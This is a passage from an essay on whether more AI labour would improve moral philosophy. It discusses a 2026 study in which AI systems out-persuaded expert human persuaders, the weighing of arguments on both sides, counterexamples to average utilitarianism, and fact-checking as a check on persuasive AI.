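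Part of their disagreement depends on how to measure the gap between technology and philosophy. Suppose technology advances by 10 units a decade and philosophy by 1. If AI makes both five times as fast, the difference grows by 45 units a decade instead of 9, but philosophy still advances one unit for every ten units of technology. The ratio matters most if the danger is that a technology arrives before anyone has thought about it, while calendar time matters more if ordinary people and governments need decades to absorb a new moral idea, however quickly philosophers produce it.

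Dai's worry applies even if AI speeds up philosophy, as long as it speeds up the technologies philosophy is supposed to guide even more. One response is to change that balance deliberately. *Differential progress*, an entry on the EA Forum, a site about doing the most good, uses the term for speeding up progress that reduces risk and delaying progress that increases it. More AI labour for moral philosophy would count as differential progress only if it made people wiser, which again depends on somebody being able to examine the results.

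### AI that persuades better than experts

An AI system that argues well might also make people worse at examining arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with either an AI system or a person, without being told which, and rated the position again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of each group of persuaders against a control group that had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

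| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Change in agreement they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the positions that everyone would argue for, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems were still more persuasive. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

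Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 to 4.1 points, measured within each experiment. (The table's figure for debaters is lower because it combines the experiments.) The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words. When the researchers made it take about as long and write about as little as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters.

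The AI's advantage seems to come largely from the amount of information it can deliver. In a typical conversation it made about 37 checkable claims, but only about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with participants' feeling that the other side had made things up.

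In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p. Singer has argued for similar giving since 1971. The AI raised donations by telling people what a donation achieves, but this doesn't show whether they had a duty to give.

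The effects were much weaker in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the change due to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the change due to human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. One conversation doesn't seem to change most people's minds permanently, though nobody has tested the effect of hundreds.

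These conversations also weren't about moral philosophy. Participants heard from only one side and had little time to look anything up. Each issue had one assigned position, so the results don't show that AI could have argued as successfully for the opposite one.

But if similar effects occur among people who examine moral arguments, more AI labour could make inquiry worse. For example, readers might examine 100 arguments a year, of which 10 are sound. If they accept 80% of the sound arguments and 20% of the unsound ones, they accept 8 sound and 18 unsound arguments. If AI makes the unsound ones so convincing that readers accept 60% of them despite being just as diligent, they accept 8 sound and 54 unsound arguments.

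### Good arguments on both sides

More arguments might not settle a question even if readers could recognise every mistake. Skilled writers could perhaps make an equally good case for either answer, as the experts did for MoReBench. If both sides have equally able AI assistants, there might be no reason for either to concede.

Whether more AI labour would settle moral questions depends largely on whether strong arguments tend to favour the true answer. If they do, a large number of independent arguments could turn a tiny advantage into near certainty, as with majority votes. For example, if each of 1,001 independent arguments has a 55% chance of favouring the true answer, the chance that most of them favour it is above 99.9%. If each has exactly a 50% chance, adding more arguments doesn't help.

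Besides independence, the calculation assumes that people write as many arguments for one side as for the other. If a campaign pays for 900 arguments for its position and its opponents can afford only 100, the count reflects what each side spent. A fairer test would give each side equally capable systems and the same resources, then check whether one side keeps running out of good replies. Philosophers could learn from the result even if they disagreed about what it meant.

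### Progress without a verdict

More labour can also help philosophers rule out wrong answers. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that philosophers already know, for example, that average utilitarianism is wrong. This is the theory that one population is better than another if its members are better off on average.

Suppose a world contains ten people in terrible agony, each with a life worth −100. If ten more people are added whose agony is slightly milder, at −90, the average rises to −95, so average utilitarianism implies that creating ten people to live in agony has improved the world. Almost nobody can accept this. The example gives a strong reason to reject average utilitarianism, though it doesn't show which theory is right.

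AI is well suited to finding counterexamples to moral theories, since it can work out what a theory implies in thousands of imaginary cases and pick out the most surprising results. A person still has to judge whether the implication is acceptable, but that may take only a minute. One good counterexample can spare readers hundreds of arguments that depend on the rejected theory.

Proofs that moral principles contradict each other can also narrow the choices. Suppose a person may accept or reject each of ten principles, so there are 1,024 possible combinations. A proof that three of the principles can't all hold rules out an eighth of these, or 128. Three such proofs about nine different principles would leave 686. Proofs like these can never reduce the number to one, because they don't rule out accepting a single principle or rejecting all ten, but they can show many people that their own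 combination is impossible.

A reader who replied to Bentham's Bulldog on Forethought's site argued that people make moral progress mainly by learning about the world. The reader compared ethics with the belief that stars still exist after they leave the observable universe. Nobody can check this directly, but physicists have plenty of evidence for the laws that imply it. Similarly, evidence that fish feel pain would make it more likely that catching them is wrong, for anyone who thinks causing pain needs a justification. The comparison is weaker for that premise, because no similar body of evidence supports or undermines it.

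All of this depends on people recognising a good objection that they couldn't have thought of themselves. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they generally can, and the example of average utilitarianism supports this, because anyone can follow the case even though it may have taken an unusual mind to invent it. The reader on Forethought's site didn't find the general claim obvious, and it is less plausible for a long argument whose quality depends on many fine distinctions.

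The *AI philosophy competition* may provide a little evidence. It offers $11,000 in prizes for essays and for creative ways of producing them, and entrants have to explain their methods. The judges include David Chalmers and the moral philosopher Hilary Greaves. The deadline is 31 October 2026, and results are due at the end of January. If the judges ranked the essays separately and mostly agreed, that would suggest that experts can recognise good AI philosophy, though they could agree on an essay's quality and still reject its conclusion.

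### Can defenders always patch a theory?

Someone who expects AI only to multiply arguments has a good reply to the example of average utilitarianism. Defenders can revise the theory so that adding a life of agony always makes the world worse and averages apply only to lives worth living. Critics then need a new counterexample, and defenders can revise the theory again. If AI helps critics refute 90 of 100 versions of a theory but also helps defenders write 900 new ones, 910 versions will remain.

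Counting theories is misleading, though, because philosophers who accept different theories could agree about more cases even as the number of theories grew. For example, all of the new versions may imply that creating people in agony doesn't improve the world, which the original version got wrong. Agreement about a case may be enough for someone who has to decide what to do.

A counterexample works best against a moral theory when nearly everyone shares the judgement that refutes it. This method fails for Singer's argument because people disagree about the judgement itself, and a million more examples of people buying coats wouldn't settle who is right. AI might find a new case that almost everyone judges the same way and that favours one side. Nobody knows how many such cases remain to be found, or whether philosophers have already found the most important ones.

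### Could checking stop a persuasive AI?

The persuasion experiments are the strongest evidence that more AI output could mislead people without settling anything. But Hackenburg and colleagues could tell which claims were inaccurate because they had a program that extracted the claims and checked them against the web. If the participants had been given that program and had paid attention to its results, the false claims might have persuaded fewer of them. AI labour used for checking could then offset some of the harm from AI labour used for persuading.

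Better checking would not remove the whole advantage, because an advocate can mislead people with accurate facts by leaving out the inconvenient ones. A reader who sees 37 true claims on one side may not ask what the other side would have said. A second AI system could supply the missing facts. There is some reason to expect this to help, since people in Carro and colleagues' experiment judged more accurately after reading Claude argue both sides.

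A moral conversation would mix factual claims with moral ones, and a fact-checker could test only the factual ones. If an AI told Omar how many meals £5 buys, a fact-checker could correct the number, but couldn't look up whether a child's distance from him makes a moral difference.
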